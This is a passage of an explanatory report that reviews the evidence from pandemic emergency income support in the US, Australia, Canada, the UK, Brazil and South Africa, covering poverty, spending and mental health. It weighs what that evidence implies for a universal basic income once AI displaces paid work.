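# What emergency pandemic income support reveals about transfers after AI displacement

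## What governments paid in the pandemic, and the argument drawn from it

During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021, governments sent money directly to more people than ever before. These payments were transfers, meaning money a government pays a person without receiving goods or labour in return. Emergency income support means the transfers that governments created or increased because of the pandemic and intended to end with it. Gentilini, in *10 lessons from the largest scale-up of cash transfers in history*, estimates that these transfers reached more than 1.3 billion people. Governments spent about $3 trillion on social protection, or about 2 per cent of GDP in the average country. In low-income countries, the transfers reached less than 10 per cent of the population. The average programme lasted four and a half months, and extended programmes ran for about six months more.

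People now cite the pandemic payments as evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence. AI displacement is the loss of paid work because AI systems do it instead, whether or not new jobs later appear. How much has happened so far is in dispute, but many people who expect a lot of it propose a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test and no work requirement. No country has paid its whole population a UBI large enough to live on for years, so anyone predicting the effects of one has to reason from other cases, and the pandemic payments are the largest available.

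### Five kinds of payment

The United States went furthest in supplementing unemployment benefits. Whittaker and Isaacs (2022), in *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits*, explain that most states replace half of a worker's average weekly wage up to a ceiling, which in July 2021 ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $855 in Massachusetts. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit, whatever the recipient had earned before. It also created a parallel benefit for self-employed and gig workers, whom the ordinary system mostly leaves out. The $600 supplement expired at the end of July 2020, and a stopgap of $300 a week followed for up to six weeks. Congress then restored a $300 supplement from late December 2020 to early September 2021, although 24 states ended some or all federal benefits early.

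Australia's Coronavirus Supplement added A$550 a fortnight to working-age benefits from 27 April 2020. Tetlow, Pope and Dalton (2020) calculate in *Coronavirus and unemployment*, a comparison of five countries, that this roughly doubled the maximum unemployment payment for a single person without dependants, to A$1,116. The government cut the supplement to A$250 in September and A$150 at the start of 2021, and ended it on 31 March 2021. The supplement excluded people on the disability and carer pensions, and a permanent rise of A$50 a fortnight replaced it (Klapdor, *Social security*). Most temporary visa holders got nothing, because Australian law bars them from social security (Klapdor, *Social security and welfare*).

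Canada created a new benefit instead of topping up the old one. The Canada Emergency Response Benefit (CERB) paid C$500 a week to people who had stopped work because of the pandemic, had not quit, and had earned at least C$5,000 in 2019 or in the twelve months before applying. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Emergency Response Benefit* (2021) describes how officials designed it in a few weeks and relied on applicants' word that they qualified, because the usual checks would have delayed payment by months. The office's later report, *Specific COVID-19 Benefits* (2022), puts the total at C$74.8 billion paid to 8.5 million people.

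The British version was small, a £20-a-week increase in Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit for low-income households in and out of work. Tetlow and colleagues put the resulting payment for a single, childless adult at £94.59 a week. The government introduced the increase for one financial year, then extended it by six months, and made the last payments on 12 October 2021, according to an internal government note published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026). Ministers did not assess the effects of ending it because, as Stedman-Scott (2021) told the House of Lords in *Universal Credit*, it "was always intended to be temporary".

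The United States sent one-off payments to most households, not only to the unemployed. There were three rounds, of $1,200, $600 and $1,400 for each adult, with further sums for children. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (2022), a federal watchdog, counts 476 million payments worth $814 billion. People did not need earnings to qualify. The payments shrank once a single person's income passed $75,000 (Brookings, *Lessons learned from Economic Impact Payments during COVID-19*, 2022), and high earners received nothing. Even so, 93.6 per cent of tax filers received something in the first round, according to the Tax Foundation.

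In 2021 the United States tried monthly child payments. Until then the Child Tax Credit had grown with a parent's earnings, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Child Tax Credit* (2021) estimates that about one taxpaying family in five earned too little to receive the full amount. For one year Congress raised the credit from $2,000 per child to $3,000, or $3,600 for a child under six, and made the full amount available even to parents with no earnings. Parents received half of it in monthly instalments from July to December, up to $250 a month per child, or $300 for a child under six (IRS, *How the expanded 2021 child tax credit can help your family*, 2021). They received the rest when they filed their tax return the following year.

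In middle-income countries the main difficulty was that many workers had never paid into any scheme. Brazil's Auxílio Emergencial went to adults without a formal job whose income fell below a limit, which a City of São Paulo guide gives as half the minimum wage per month, or three minimum wages for the whole family. The grant paid R$600 a month, or R$1,200 to single mothers, and reached some 66 million people, over 30 per cent of the population, according to LatinNews' *Emergency handout extended as economic recession confirmed*. The federal audit court's *Quarto Relatório de Acompanhamento Especial das Medidas de Resposta à Crise* (2020) put the cost for July 2020 alone at R$45.8 billion. The government halved the grant to R$300 for the last months of the year. A further round in 2021 paid between R$150 and R$375, and Brasil de Fato reported that it dropped 22.6 million earlier recipients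 and took no new applicants. In May 2020 South Africa began a grant of R350 a month for adults with no income and no other state support and, unusually, has kept renewing it.

Wage subsidies paid employers to keep workers on the payroll. Britain's furlough scheme covered 80 per cent of a worker's pay up to £2,500 a month, and Tetlow and colleagues estimated that 24 per cent of the labour force was on it by May 2020. Australia's JobKeeper gave firms that had lost enough turnover a flat A$750 a week per employee. Firms had to pass on the full amount, even to employees who had previously earned less. Canada's wage subsidy cost C$100.7 billion, more than CERB. These schemes matter here because commentators often include them in the total when they call the pandemic a trial of basic income.

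The table compares the main payments to individuals. Its coverage figures come from Tetlow and colleagues for the $600 supplement, GAO's *Stimulus Checks* (2022) for the checks and the child credit, Ziffer's *Could Artificial Intelligence and a Universal Basic Income Eliminate 'Meaningless' Jobs?* (2025) for Australia, and Rutley's *Universal Credit* (2021) for Britain.

| Payment | Amount | Dates | Coverage | Departure from a UBI |
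|---|---|---|---|---|
| US $600 supplement | $600 a week on top of regular benefit | April to July 2020 | 18% of the labour force on unemployment benefits in early May 2020 | Only for people who had lost work |
| US stimulus checks | $1,200, $600 and $1,400 per adult | Three rounds from March 2020 to March 2021 | About 165 million people | Not regular; excluded high earners |
| 2021 Child Tax Credit | Up to $250 or $300 a month per child | July to December 2021 | About 84% of children | Only for families with children; reduced for higher earners |
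| Australia, Coronavirus Supplement | A$550 a fortnight, then A$250, then A$150 | April 2020 to March 2021 | About 2.2 million people | Only for people already on a means-tested benefit |
| Canada, CERB | C$500 a week | March to October 2020 | 8.5 million people | Required past earnings and a loss of work |
| UK, Universal Credit uplift | £20 a week | April 2020 to October 2021 | 5.8 million people on the benefit in September 2021 | Means-tested by household; very small |
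| Brazil, Auxílio Emergencial | R$600 a month, later R$300 | April to December 2020, with a smaller round in 2021 | About 66 million people | Excluded formal workers and higher incomes |
| South Africa, R350 grant | R350 a month | From May 2020, renewed since | Several million adults | Only for people with no other income; very small |

### Whether any of this was a basic income

Ziffer, reporting for the Australian broadcaster ABC, writes that Australia "essentially did it during COVID", and that at one point more than 43 per cent of adults were receiving a regular payment free of obligations. JobKeeper supported up to 4 million people and the Coronavirus Supplement another 2.2 million. Together they make up about 30 per cent of Australia's roughly 20 million adults, so the 43 per cent must also include people on other benefits. JobKeeper was not free of obligations, because workers received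 it through their employers, who could still ask them to work.

Mäntyneva and Hiilamo (2024) made the comparison more systematically in *How did COVID-19 Social Security Measures Resemble Universal Basic Income?* They searched the 38 countries of the OECD, most of them rich, for new payments that cut across the usual categories such as unemployment or sickness, and found thirteen in eleven countries. They compared each with the standard definition of a basic income, which is universal, periodic and individual, with no means test or work requirement. Every payment met some of these conditions. Only Japan and South Korea paid everyone, and neither payment fully met the definition. Japan sent each resident's money to the head of the household. South Korea paid by household, scaled the sum to family size and gave part of it as gift certificates for local markets. It had first planned to exclude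 the richest 30 per cent.

The payments that came closest to covering everyone were lump sums, while regular payments went mostly to people who were poor or out of work. The 2021 Child Tax Credit is perhaps the best partial match because it was paid regularly and did not depend on whether a parent worked, but its monthly payments lasted half a year. Almost everything in the table also had an end date that recipients could know in advance, although governments sometimes moved it.

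### Reading the evidence

The simplest concept used in studies of these programmes is the replacement rate, which is benefits as a share of lost earnings. In a state that pays half of former wages, someone who had earned $1,200 a week would normally get $600, a replacement rate of 50 per cent. The $600 supplement raised that to $1,200, or 100 per cent. Someone who had earned $600 would get $300 plus the $600 supplement, or 150 per cent. In general, for a weekly wage *w* and ignoring the ceiling on state benefits, the rate was 0.5 + 600/*w*, so anyone who had earned under $1,200 received more out of work than in their old job while the supplement lasted. Ceilings lowered that break-even point. In Mississippi, where the state maximum was $235, nobody could draw more than $835 a week.

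The flat sum explains why the American benefits look so unusual. Tetlow and colleagues calculate that the maximum benefit exceeded 90 per cent of average wages in every US state and 120 per cent in 21 of them. Unemployment benefits covered 16 per cent of the median wage in Britain and 34 per cent in Australia. These figures compare benefits with a typical wage rather than with each claimant's lost pay, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

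Money can change how much people work in two ways. One is the income effect, where people change their hours because they are richer, even though an extra hour of work pays the same as before. Suppose a woman earns $25 an hour for 40 hours a week and starts to receive $200 a week that she keeps however much she works, so an extra hour still earns her $25. If she now works 38 hours because she can afford to, the two-hour drop is the income effect.

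The substitution effect is the change in how much people work that comes from a change in the reward for working. CERB, for example, paid C$2,000 over four weeks and at first allowed no earnings. A full-time job at C$15 an hour paid C$2,400 for 160 hours over the same four weeks, so taking it raised a CERB recipient's income by only C$400, or C$2.50 an hour. The Auditor General found that officials knew from the start that this could discourage work. In mid-April 2020 they began to let recipients earn up to C$1,000 in four weeks and keep the whole benefit. That made part-time work pay, but it also created a benefit cliff, because a part-timer earning C$1,000 now had C$3,000 in all, more than the full-time worker's C$2,400.

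A UBI would have an income effect but no substitution effect of its own, because nobody loses it by taking a job. The taxes that fund it might have a substitution effect. Benefits such as CERB and the $600 supplement have both effects, so their effect on work does not directly predict that of a UBI. The expanded child credit also had both, though less obviously, because when Congress gave the full amount to parents without earnings, it removed the old credit's small reward for starting work.

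Many researchers estimate a payment's effect using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that received the payment with the change in a similar group that did not. As an invented example, suppose the share of people skipping meals fell from 40 to 25 per cent among Australians who got the Coronavirus Supplement, and from 30 to 28 per cent among disability pensioners, who did not get it. The share fell by 15 points in the first group and 2 in the second, so the estimated effect of the supplement is a 13-point reduction. This estimate relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the supplement.

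Lockdown makes that assumption less plausible. Australia told people to stay at home on 29 March 2020, announced JobKeeper the next day and began paying the supplement four weeks later. Any change that autumn had several possible causes, which affected some people more than others. The closures, for example, hurt people who had been looking for bar work more than people on a disability pension.

The makeup of the recipient group also changed. Klapdor reports that the number of people on Australia's two main unemployment benefits doubled, from about 816,000 in February 2020 to 1,636,000 in May. Most of the newcomers had been in work weeks earlier, and many probably had savings. If 40 per cent of the old recipients and 10 per cent of the new ones were in hardship, the overall rate would fall to about 25 per cent even if benefit rates stayed the same. This shift may distort studies that compare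 successive snapshots of recipients, but not those that follow the same people over time.

Australia also relaxed its "mutual obligations", the job-search and other duties attached to benefits, at about the time it raised the benefits. Good Shepherd's *Social security and time use during COVID-19*, a survey of 173 people, calls the combination a natural experiment. It was a natural experiment in two changes at once, so a recipient who felt better in June 2020 could have been responding to either. This matters less to an advocate of UBI, which would also come without duties, than to anyone who wants to know what effect the cash had on its own.

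The effect of benefits on work is even harder to judge. With bars and shops closed by law, a generous benefit could hardly draw people away from jobs there, so a small measured effect on employment in April 2020 is weak evidence about an ordinary labour market. Fear of infection biases estimates the other way, making the effect look larger, because some people who stayed at home would have done so without the benefit. The withdrawal of benefits in 2021 offers somewhat better comparisons, notably between the US states that stopped early and those that carried on, though states decided for themselves whether to stop early and were not assigned at random.

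### The inference to an AI economy

Australia has debated this argument unusually openly. Ben Spies-Butcher, a political economist and, according to Information Age's *The value of work in the age of AI*, head of the Centre for Future Work, a research body, told Ziffer that JobKeeper and the supplement showed a country can give everyone enough for a basic, decent life: "It proved that we could do it." He ties this to AI because he thinks an income floor without barriers matters more when the risks people face are changing fast. Elise Klein, a public policy scholar at the Australian National University, found that the extra income let people clear debts and meet basic needs, which put them in a better position to look for work.

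Simon Cowan, research director of the Centre for Independent Studies, a think tank on the free-market right, drew the opposite lesson. He said the pandemic had "probably confirmed some of my scepticism about UBI". He cited the many Australians who, when the government let them withdraw some of their superannuation (retirement savings) early, spent the money on gambling, alcohol and take-away food. This is indirect evidence about transfers, because the money was people's own savings, which they chose to withdraw in lump sums. Cowan also concedes that there was little else to buy at the time.

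Some on the left also doubt the argument. *The Pandemic Hasn't Made the Case for Universal Basic Income*, a 2021 essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, grants that cash kept households and the economy afloat and that the payments looked like a selective trial run of UBI, but denies that an emergency supplies a model for normal times. That view is compatible with every favourable finding about what the payments did in 2020.

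The case for reading the pandemic as support for permanent transfers in an AI economy rests on four premises:

1. The cash caused the effects that researchers measured.
2. Those effects would survive if the payment were permanent.
3. They would survive if the lost jobs did not come back.
4. A government could finance the payment.

The difficulties with lockdown concern the first premise, and the second premise is about time. A person who expects $600 a week to stop in July has reason to save some of it and to stay in touch with an old employer. The same person, promised a payment for life, might retrain, have a child, retire early or ask for higher wages. Hardly any of these responses could appear in a programme lasting a few months.

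The third premise concerns whether recipients expected to return to work. In 2020 many had a job to go back to, or thought they had, and wage subsidies were meant to preserve those jobs. According to the Auditor General, total hours worked in Canada fell by 28 per cent between February and April 2020 and were back at their earlier level by May 2021. Someone whose occupation AI has taken over could not expect to return to it, and it is an open question whether money would protect that person's health or habits in the same way.

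As for the fourth, governments in 2020 were covering a shortfall they expected to pass, whereas a UBI needs revenue every year. About eight years before the ABC's report, Cowan estimated that Australia would have to find a further A$170 billion to A$190 billion annually, even after cutting more generous benefits down to the UBI's level. The whole federal budget was then about A$450 billion. Advocates might answer that an economy in which AI does most of the work would be much richer than Australia's was then, but that argument doesn't rest on the pandemic.

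A premise can hold for one outcome and fail for another. Cash lifts people over a poverty line almost by arithmetic, and making the payment permanent would not obviously change that, but a finding about job search in a locked-down city may not apply at all in normal conditions. Sceptics face the same test. Cowan's argument from what people bought or how little they worked in 2020 to what they would do under a UBI requires that the money, not the lockdown, explains their behaviour, and that the behaviour would persist with a permanent payment and no lockdown.

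## Poverty, hardship and spending while the payments ran

A payment larger than the gap between a household's income and the poverty line automatically lifts the household over that line, unless its other income drops in response. Whether the family then eats better, pays off a debt or saves the money depends on what its members do. Researchers measured both poverty and how families used the money during the pandemic, and the most dramatic results were for poverty.

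### Measured poverty

The most quoted Australian figure is that poverty among people on unemployment benefits fell from 67 per cent to 7 per cent. Money magazine's *JobKeeper spared Aussies from poverty but what happens when it ends* gives this figure for people on Newstart (the old name of JobSeeker, the main unemployment benefit) or Youth Allowance, the equivalent for young people. It comes from *COVID-19 JobKeeper and JobSeeker impacts on poverty and housing stress*, in which Phillips, Gray and Biddle used a model built at the Australian National University to simulate poverty under different payment rates and economic conditions. The 7 per cent is therefore a modelled estimate of poverty under the new rates, which no survey had yet measured.

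The position of the poverty line explains most of the fall in poverty. *Winding back JobKeeper and JobSeeker will push 740,000 Australians into poverty*, published in The Conversation, puts the line at half the median household income, adjusted for household size, which came to about A$816 a fortnight. JobSeeker paid A$565.70 without the Coronavirus Supplement and about A$1,115 with it, so the supplement moved a single person with no other income from A$250 below the line to A$299 above it. When the government cut the supplement in September, the payment fell to A$815, one dollar under the line. That person would count as poor again in a headcount, although they still had about A$249 a fortnight more than before the pandemic.

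The same model produced the claim that JobKeeper and the supplement together saved 2.2 million Australians from poverty. The modellers estimated that with neither payment, the number of poor people would have risen from 1.6 million to 3.8 million.

Survey data also show that poverty fell. UNSW's *One in eight people in Australia is living in poverty* (2022) summarises a report by the university and the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which campaigns for higher benefits. According to the report, which uses official statistics, poverty in the whole population fell from 14.6 per cent in the first quarter of 2020 to 12 per cent in the second, and child poverty fell from 19 to 13.7 per cent. Single adults living on benefits went from A$134 a week below the poverty line to A$146 above it, a gain of A$280, and the supplement alone was worth A$275 a week. This report used a higher poverty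 line, A$978 a fortnight, but the full supplement was large enough to lift these recipients above either line.

UNSW credits the higher benefits with lifting 646,000 people out of poverty, but that is the entire fall between the two quarters, and JobKeeper started in the second. ACOSS's *Average poverty gap by main source of income*, a breakdown for 2019–20, suggests the supplement played a smaller role. The number of people in poverty fell by 389,000 in households living mainly on social security and by 401,000 in households living mainly on wages. ACOSS thinks JobKeeper probably explains the fall in wage-earning households. *Poverty in the age of coronavirus* (2020), from the Australia Institute, a left-leaning think tank, attributes a reduction of 425,000 to the supplement alone. The methods differ, but about 400,000 looks like a better estimate of the supplement's effect than 646,000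 or 2.2 million.

The average shortfall among people who stayed poor fell only slightly, from A$323 a week in the March quarter to A$310 in the June quarter. One likely reason is that the supplement excluded disability pensioners and most temporary visa holders.

*The Impact of Conditional Cash Transfers on Poverty, Inequality, and Employment* (Nazareno and de Castro Galvao, 2023) measures the effect of Brazil's emergency grant using a monthly government survey that ran from May to November 2020 and recorded the grant separately from other income. In August, 2.6 per cent of Brazilians were living on less than $5.50 a day, adjusted for local prices. Subtracting the grant from each family's income raises that share to 14.7 per cent. By November the government had halved the grant, and the shares were 6.9 per cent with it and 12.7 per cent without it. Black children gained the most. In May about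 7 per cent of them were under the line with the grant and 30 per cent without it, compared with 5 and 17 per cent of white children.

Inequality fell too. The Gini coefficient measures it on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. In August it was 0.44 with the grant and 0.53 without it. Brazil had never before recorded a figure below 0.50.

Subtracting the grant from household income accurately shows its effect only if families would have earned the same without it. Nazareno and de Castro Galvao found that each extra real of aid per head was associated with about a quarter of a real less in household income. They think this is mostly because the aid reached families whose earnings had collapsed. But if some people earned less because they had the grant, the subtraction exaggerates its effect. They warn against reading their results as causal,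 since the survey has no data from before the pandemic. They also dropped households with no income and the richest 1 per cent, which makes poverty and inequality look lower.

This may be why other estimates are less dramatic. Nazareno and de Castro Galvao estimate that extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $1.90 a day, stayed below 1 per cent throughout the period, compared with 6.5 per cent in 2019. Masri and colleagues, whose work they cite, estimate that it fell only from 5 to 4 per cent, but would have reached 14 per cent without the grant. Both teams find that extreme poverty was lower after the first months of Brazil's deep recession than before it, but they disagree about whether the grant nearly eliminated it.

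In the United States, the Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure, which counts tax credits and benefits as income, put child poverty at 5.2 per cent in 2021, down from 9.7 per cent in 2020. Parolin and colleagues at Columbia University estimated that the expanded Child Tax Credit cut child poverty by 40 per cent, according to *Early evidence on federal government income supports* (2022), a review by Equitable Growth, which funds some of the economists it cites. Equitable Growth's *New research highlights the impact of COVID-era unconditional cash benefits* reports that Bruce Meyer of the University of Chicago and his colleagues argue that the credit has been given too much of the praise, and that unemployment benefits and stimulus checks did more in 2021. Their argument matters for the comparison with a UBI because the checks went to nearly everyone, while the unemployment benefits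 went only to people who had lost work.

### Food and other hardship

Surveys that ask whether families had enough to eat come closer to what people care about than a poverty count does. James Ziliak and co-authors reviewed the studies of the Child Tax Credit and, according to Equitable Growth, concluded that it reduced food insufficiency by around 25 per cent and food insecurity by 15 per cent. Food insufficiency means not having enough to eat, while food insecurity also includes, for example, worrying that food will run out. These are relative reductions, so if 12 households in 100 had been short of food, a 25 per cent reduction would leave 9. The effects were strongest in the poorest households and those headed by a person of colour.

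The credit is easier to study than most pandemic payments. Childless households did not get it, which gives researchers a comparison group, and the monthly instalments began in July 2021, some months after the last round of stimulus checks. The comparison is imperfect because federal unemployment supplements were also ending that summer, at different times in different states. If parents relied on those supplements more or less than other adults did, some of the measured effect comes from the loss of the supplements rather than from the credit.

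Parents' reports of how they used the money fit the food results. A research review by David Johnson, Jonathan Fisher and Jake Schild found that lower-income families tended to spend the credit and higher-income families tended to save it. Families who spent it mostly bought basics such as food and housing, or paid for child care and school supplies.

The Australian evidence on hardship is much thinner. *An exploratory study examining the changes to Australia's social security system*, by Klein, Cook and colleagues, surveyed people who had received the Coronavirus Supplement. Respondents found it easier to meet basic needs and reported gains in wellbeing and in their efforts to find work. The sample was only 92 people, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 supplement helped jobseekers afford groceries, feel dignity and look for work*. Even with a random sample of that size, a finding of 50 per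 cent could be wrong by ten points either way.

Every respondent had both the money and the relaxed job-search duties, so even a bigger sample would not have separated their effects. This is a minor problem for grocery spending, since relief from job-search appointments saves people little on food, but it matters more for wellbeing and work.

### Spending by people on unemployment benefits

The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is the share of each extra dollar that people spend within a stated period. Someone who receives $1,000 and spends $300 more that month than they otherwise would have has a one-month MPC of 0.3. Because people can save the money, researchers can't calculate an MPC from the size of the payment, as they can a fall in measured poverty.

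The best evidence comes from *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024. It uses anonymised records from JPMorgan Chase, whose data cover 44 million households, to follow about 1.5 million spells on unemployment benefits in 2020. The records show which week a benefit arrived and what the household spent that week. They omit most purchases of cars and other durable goods, and the study excludes people without steady earnings before the pandemic.

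People normally cut their spending when they lose their jobs, but in the spring of 2020 Americans who lost theirs spent more than before the pandemic, while people still in work spent less. Earlier work by Ganong, Noel and Vavra found that the $600 supplement had raised the median replacement rate to about 145 per cent, so a typical recipient's income rose when they lost their job. Spending fell as soon as the supplement stopped at the end of July and recovered when the $300 version began in January 2021.

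Ganong and colleagues first used payment delays to estimate how much of this the money caused. State offices were overwhelmed, so some people who lost their pay at the end of March got their first benefit in April and others waited until June. The two groups had spent similar amounts before the benefits arrived. The researchers compared how each group's spending changed between March and May and found that people spent 42 cents of each dollar of benefits within a month. The true figure could be higher, because those who waited eventually received back pay and may have spent a little more expecting it.

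This comparison covers the whole benefit, not just the supplement, and it dates from the most confused weeks of the pandemic. The researchers therefore repeated it each time the supplement changed. The table gives the estimates from their August 2023 revision.

| Change in benefits | Comparison group | One-month MPC |
|---|---|---|
| First benefit arrives, spring 2020 | Unemployed people still waiting for theirs | 0.42 |
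| $600 supplement ends, July 2020 | Employed people with similar earlier incomes | 0.31 |
| $300 supplement starts, January 2021 | Employed people with similar earlier incomes | 0.28 |
| $300 supplement ends, summer 2021 | Employed people, or unemployed people in states that stopped later | 0.27 to 0.39 |

The researchers also built a model to estimate spending over longer periods. In it, a worker who drew the $600 supplement from April to July 2020 received $10,200 and spent $4,080 of it by the end of July and about $5,400 by the end of October. The supplement raised the country's total consumer spending by an average of 2.7 per cent while it lasted, and did little to slow people's return to work. The American Economic Association's *Job search and unemployment insurance* (2024) also reports that the published article found a significant rise in spending and little impact on job finding.

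These numbers puzzled economists because the recipients were no longer short of cash. In the standard model, people spend extra money quickly when they have no savings and cannot borrow. Someone with savings who knows that a payment will stop in July should save much of it to keep spending steady in August. As American recipients built up savings, the median household that became unemployed in the pandemic rose from the 35th to the 65th percentile of the pre-pandemic distribution of cash on hand. Yet recipients still spent a large part of each extra dollar and cut back sharply when the supplement stopped.

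Households whose 2018 bank records showed little in reserve had an MPC of 0.53 in the backlog comparison, against 0.29 for those that had kept more. A shortage of cash in 2018 should not affect the spending of a household with money in the bank in 2020. Ganong and colleagues conclude that some people have a lasting tendency to spend what they have, which keeps their savings low in ordinary times. In their account, lack of cash still matters but cannot explain the whole pattern.

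The spending model fits the data only if unemployed people discount the future at 22 per cent a year, twice the rate for the general population. Recipients must also have expected the supplement to last as long as their benefits did, and been surprised each time it ended. If recipients did spend as though the supplement would continue, their spending is a better guide to a lasting payment than the supplement's short life would suggest. That would weaken the objection that people treat temporary money differently from permanent money. But bank records can't show what anyone expected. Some people may have thought Congress would renew the money, and others may have known the end date and failed to prepare for it.

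### Stimulus checks and early pension withdrawals

Estimates of how much of the stimulus checks people spent range from 10 to 46 per cent in a review by Equitable Growth. The low figure comes from a government survey of household spending and covers only nondurable goods and services within three months. The high figure comes from Ezra Karger and Aastha Rajan of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, who used bank account data. They found that the share spent was 60 per cent among people who seemed to live from one pay cheque to the next and 24 per cent among people who saved more.

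Universal payments thus put a good deal of money into the accounts of people who don't need to spend it. Raj Chetty and colleagues found that the checks raised spending in poor neighbourhoods but not noticeably in rich ones. For a government trying to revive demand in a recession, this is a reason to target the money. It is a weaker objection to a permanent UBI, whose advocates mainly want to give people security, which savings provide. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, reports that in March 2022 low-income families still had about 70 per cent more in their checking accounts than before the pandemic, or roughly $700 on top of a typical $1,000.

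Sceptics are more interested in what people bought. In 2020 Australia let people who had lost work or hours withdraw up to A$10,000 from their superannuation before the end of June, and up to A$10,000 more later in the year. Cowan's remark about gambling, alcohol and take-away food refers to this money. Firms that track bank transactions reported that people who made withdrawals spent more on these things.

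Because the money came from their own savings, the scheme attracted people who badly needed cash or gave the future little weight. A UBI would also go to everyone who left their savings alone. Lockdown also distorted the pattern. With restaurants, pubs and gaming rooms shut, people ordered food in and bet online. Online bets show up in bank data but coins put into gambling machines don't, so some of the apparent increase was probably old habits becoming visible.

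Cowan's evidence is consistent with the finding from actual transfers that some people spend most of the cash available to them, but this doesn't mean they waste it. Ganong and colleagues found nothing unusual in the mix of things unemployed Americans bought with the supplements, and parents who spent the child credit mostly reported buying necessities. However, parents may not admit to gambling in a survey, and bank records show when someone withdrew cash but not what they did with it.

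## Mental health and wellbeing

Australia roughly doubled its unemployment payment in April 2020. Recipients became more satisfied with their lives, but their satisfaction returned to its earlier level when the extra money stopped. This is the main finding of *JobSeeker supplement boosted well-being and reduced financial stress* (2025) by the e61 Institute, an Australian economic research group. The institute used HILDA, a survey that interviews the same households every year.

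The e61 research note *Cost of living crisis relief* reports that wellbeing, measured by life satisfaction, rose by about 4 per cent among recipients of the pandemic supplement, and that their financial stress fell by 7 percentage points. The effect was much larger among people who had received the supplement for at least six months. Wellbeing rose by more than 25 per cent among people who got more than half of their annual income from JobSeeker, most of whom were long-term recipients. Wellbeing and financial stress returned to their pre-pandemic levels in 2021, after the supplement ended.

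Pelin Akyol, a research manager at e61, said the supplement "hugely improved well-being". That describes the long-term recipients better than the average recipient. On a 0-to-10 scale, a 4 per cent rise takes someone from 7 to about 7.3, while a 25 per cent rise takes someone from 6 to 7.5.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

A panel survey follows the same people over time, so researchers can compare each person's answers with those they gave a year earlier. This avoids the distortion caused by people joining the benefit rolls in 2020.

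The e61 Institute also reports that the share of JobSeeker recipients who struggled with bills fell from a quarter in 2019 to a fifth a year later. If each figure covers whoever was on the payment that year, some of the fall may be due to newcomers, many of whom probably had savings.

A panel can't show how recipients would have felt in 2020 without the money, but mental health was worsening across Australia. *Evaluating How Mental Health Changed in Australia through the COVID-19 Pandemic* estimates that the share of people with a likely serious mental illness rose from 6.3 per cent before the pandemic to 17.7 per cent in early July 2020. Another study, which followed a group of Australians over time, put the share at only 10.6 per cent in April, so the size of the rise is uncertain. If recipients would otherwise have followed the general trend, the 4 per cent gain understates the supplement's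 effect.

But long-term recipients may not have followed it. They had no job to lose, and unemployment may have felt less shameful once hundreds of thousands of other people were in the same position. The government had also relaxed their job-search duties. Any of these could have raised their life satisfaction even without extra money.

The reversal in 2021 means that a rival explanation has to involve something that began in 2020 and ended by the next year's interviews. Relief from job-search duties might fit that pattern, but ordinary year-to-year drift in people's answers fits poorly.

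The reversal suggests that the gain depended on continued payments. It doesn't show whether people would get used to permanent payments. OpenResearch's three-year American trial and a longer one in Kenya are better suited to testing that.

### Distress from one payment rate to the next

Annual interviews are too far apart to show whether people's mood changed when the payments did. Ferdi Botha, Peter Butterworth and Roger Wilkins used a survey with 32 waves between April 2020 and March 2021, which included 3,843 unemployed Australians. They counted people as mentally distressed if they had felt depressed or anxious most or all of the time in the past week, and as financially stressed if they were moderately or severely worried about paying for essentials.

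An article on the policy site Austaxpolicy reports that both kinds of stress fell after the first A$550 payments and rose after each cut. The supplement was associated with lower financial stress when it paid A$550 or A$250, but not when it paid A$150. The association held for both men and women, and for people under 50. There was little sign of it among people aged 50 to 64, who tend to have larger financial reserves.

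Botha and his co-authors found no direct link between the supplement and mental distress, but they did find an indirect one. Receiving the supplement was associated with less financial stress, which was in turn associated with less mental distress. This is what one would expect if the money itself helped. However, depression can also make bills feel more threatening, so mental distress may account for some of the financial stress. The analysis also had no comparison group of unemployed people who did not receive the supplement.

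American data also suggest that material hardship affects mental health. Pan, Fan and Goetz (2026), in *Economic shocks, food insufficiency and mental health*, analysed about a million survey responses from April 2020 to March 2021. They estimate that going short of food harmed mental health more than losing income did. To their surprise, unemployment had no statistically significant effect. They suggest this may be because unemployment benefits were generous, or because people without jobs could not catch the virus at work. They had no outside event, such as a lottery, that made some people hungry and not others, so their estimates rely on a statistical technique that derives comparisons from patterns in the survey data.

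Recipients' accounts are consistent with the numbers. For *In their own words*, Bower, Donohoe-Bales and colleagues (2022) asked Australians open questions about their mental health between March and June 2021, as the supplement was ending. Of the 1,037 people who answered, 48 mentioned things that had protected their mental health, among them JobKeeper and the supplement. One woman could pay for essential medical treatment for the first time in years. Another, who had a disability and had earlier thought of suicide, said that with the supplement "money wasn't so tight".

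Another 28 people described distress at the prospect of losing the payments or having them cut. Good Shepherd's survey also found anxiety at the time of the first cut. These counts don't show how common such feelings were, because respondents in Bower's study were not asked directly about the payments, and most people on higher incomes had no reason to mention them. But the responses do suggest that some of the harm from withdrawal came before the money stopped.

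### The disagreement over the Child Tax Credit

Researchers have studied the mental health effects of the 2021 Child Tax Credit more closely than those of any other American pandemic payment, but they disagree about whether the credit had any.

Batra, Jackson and Hamad (2023) found in *Effects of the 2021 Expanded Child Tax Credit on Adults’ Mental Health* that the credit improved poorer parents' mental health. They used 812,314 responses to the Household Pulse Survey, an online survey that the Census Bureau ran throughout the pandemic. The survey included two screening questions on depression and two on anxiety, and they counted anyone who scored 3 or more on either pair as at high risk of that condition.

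They used a triple difference, which adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences. They first took the change among parents with household incomes under $35,000 and subtracted the change among childless adults with similarly low incomes. They then did the same for people with higher incomes and subtracted that result from the first. If school reopenings upset lower- and higher-income parents equally, for instance, the last step removes that effect.

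The share of low-income parents at high risk of anxiety fell by 3.4 percentage points from about a quarter, a reduction of roughly 13 per cent. The share at high risk of depression fell by 1.7 points. Both risks fell more among Black parents than among white parents. Parents did not use more therapy or medication, so better access to treatment does not explain the improvement.

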